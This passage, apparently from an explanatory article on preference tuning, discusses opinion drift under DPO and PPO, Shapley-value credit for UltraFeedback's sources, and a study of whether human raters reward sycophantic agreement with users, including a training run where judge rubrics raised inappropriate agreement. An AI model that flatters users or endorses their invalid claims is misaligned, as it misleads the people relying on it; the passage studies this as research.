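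But every pair in the artificial dataset concerns a contested topic, while UltraFeedback mixes such pairs with questions about code, homework and much else. The small drift could therefore come from their rarity in UltraFeedback as well as their similarity. Training on only the original answers to the same 9,453 prompts would help separate the two. If opinions still barely moved, similarity would be the better explanation.

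The results also depend on the algorithm. With the artificial pairs, PPO moved the WildChat-trained Llama by at most 14 points on any topic. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model. Yet after SFT on Alpaca, they report PPO shifts of up to 54 points. Those figures need checking. The tables for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models have the same 198 drift values but different timings, so one table was probably copied over the other.

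Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion about Gemini in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, reporting that most of the model's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warns against extending this to other model families, and Goodfire's results support that warning. SFT may set most of a model's behaviour, but preference tuning can still weaken part of it.

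### Whether raters reward agreement

A common explanation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is that human raters prefer it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this preference in three datasets of human judgments. The judgments in HH-RLHF come from Anthropic's crowdworkers, and those in Chatbot Arena come from visitors to a public website who vote between two models' answers. Community Alignment, which was designed to capture differing values, uses paid annotators in five countries.

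The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model rated how much each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also judged whether the claim was true, since agreeing with a correct statement isn't sycophancy. The "gap" in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

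| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement more when the user was right. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships. "Human feedback" is therefore too broad a category to blame. The three groups had different instructions and roles and saw different prompts and answers, so the table can't show which of these mattered most.

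These figures describe what the three datasets reward, but they don't show what a model would learn from them, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on the datasets. A model might learn only to confirm true statements, or it might learn to agree with users more generally. The effect can also be limited to one topic. In Goodfire's physics example, DPO on Dolci left overall sycophancy about the same but increased praise for pseudo-profound physics questions.

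Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a training experiment on instructions for judge models. They picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery. For each value, they wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasised it and one that suppressed it, then used the judge's scores to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the instructions that emphasised the values. Values picked at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. The wording of grading instructions can therefore affect the model, but the effect was modest even for values chosen to produce it.

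### Dividing credit among UltraFeedback's sources

Even when a dataset has a clear effect, its parts may overlap. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit among the parts by averaging how much each one adds over every possible order of adding them.

Suppose training on UltraFeedback's ShareGPT prompts alone raises a model's score by 6 points, training on its FLAN prompts alone raises it by 4, and training on both raises it by 8. Their effects partly overlap, so each source adds 2 points less when the other is already included.

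| Order | Added by ShareGPT | Added by FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT first | 6 | 2 |
| FLAN first | 4 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 3 |

The two values add up to the full gain of 8. For $n$ sources, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all sources, $S$ is any group of them without source $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score after training on that group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the sources in $S$ come before $i$. This is the only rule that always distributes the whole gain, treats interchangeable sources equally, gives nothing to a source that never changes the score, and adds up correctly when one combines two scores.

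UltraFeedback has nine prompt sources if one counts FLAN's four parts separately, and these form 511 possible groups. Training a model on each would be very expensive. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, need only nine training runs, one per source. They show that with DPO and related methods, under ideal conditions, the shifts from separate sources simply add up:

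$$s_S(y) = c(x) + \sum_{i \in S} s_i(y)$$

Here $s_i(y)$ is the shift in an answer's log-probability after training on source $i$ alone, $s_S(y)$ is the shift after training on all the sources in $S$ one after another, and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. If training on ShareGPT raises the log-probability of the long egg answer by 2 relative to the short one, and training on FLAN lowers it by 0.5, then training on one and then the other should raise it by 1.5.

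Real training does not reach the ideal, so Tamine and colleagues compared these sums with models they had trained on three, six or nine sources in turn. The errors were at most twice the difference between repeated runs of the same training. This is close enough for a rough ranking, but they tested only four small models, all already instruction-tuned.

To get the scores $v(S)$, the researchers had each starting model write 16 short answers to a prompt. They then used the sums to find which answer each combination of sources would favour, and scored those answers with three reward models. On a small Qwen model, most FLAN sources earned little credit. ShareGPT and UltraChat earned clearly more credit than the rest under one reward model, UltraRM. But UltraFeedback's makers had trained UltraRM partly on UltraFeedback, so its scores aren't independent evidence of which parts of the dataset are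 valuable. The sources also kept their original sizes, which may have helped ShareGPT, the largest.

A Shapley value depends on the chosen score. A source of warnings about old eggs might get a lot of credit if the score measures safety and none if it measures brevity. Tamine and colleagues also divide credit only among sources of prompts. The same pool of models answered all the prompts and GPT-4 rated all the answers, so their results don't measure how much GPT-4's ratings contributed.

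### Whether raters and judges are the authors of a model's values

The experiment with reversed labels is the best evidence that whoever assigns preference labels decides what the model will say. Bhatia and colleagues kept the prompts and answers the same and changed only which answer was labeled better. The model's stance on abortion moved by more than 80 points in one direction or the other. The rubric experiment supports the same conclusion, and Goodfire traced weaker refusals to pairs in which the compliant answer was preferred.

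There are also good reasons to doubt that raters' opinions shape the model. In the datasets that developers reuse, most pairs don't offer a choice between opinions, so raters have little chance to impose their own. Anthropic's workers could only choose between answers its models had written, and in some of Olmo 3's pairs nobody made a choice. The developer also chooses the dataset, what to filter out and the algorithm, and the same pairs can change a model a great deal with DPO but hardly at all with PPO.

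Shapley values divide credit for a gain in a model's score between a dataset's answers and its preference labels. DPO needs both, so if together they raise the score by 8 points, each gets 4, whatever the raters preferred. Shapley values therefore don't settle authorship, which depends more on whether a different rater would have produced a different model.

It makes sense to credit raters or judges with a particular behaviour if changing their labels would change it, but crediting them with a model's values in general goes too far. For the political opinions of a model trained on WildChat and then UltraFeedback, GPT-3.5 is a more likely source than GPT-4, because it wrote the neutral answers and refusals that the model imitated during SFT. Human raters may still have shaped those opinions, since OpenAI had tuned GPT-3.5 on human preferences, but OpenAI's raters would not appear in any record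 of the preference dataset.

UltraFeedback would allow a more direct test of GPT-4's influence. Someone could have a different judge score the same four answers to each prompt, make new pairs by the same rule, and train two otherwise identical models several times each, one on the original pairs and one on the new ones. Comparing Notus with Zephyr can't isolate GPT-4's influence because both relied on its scores.
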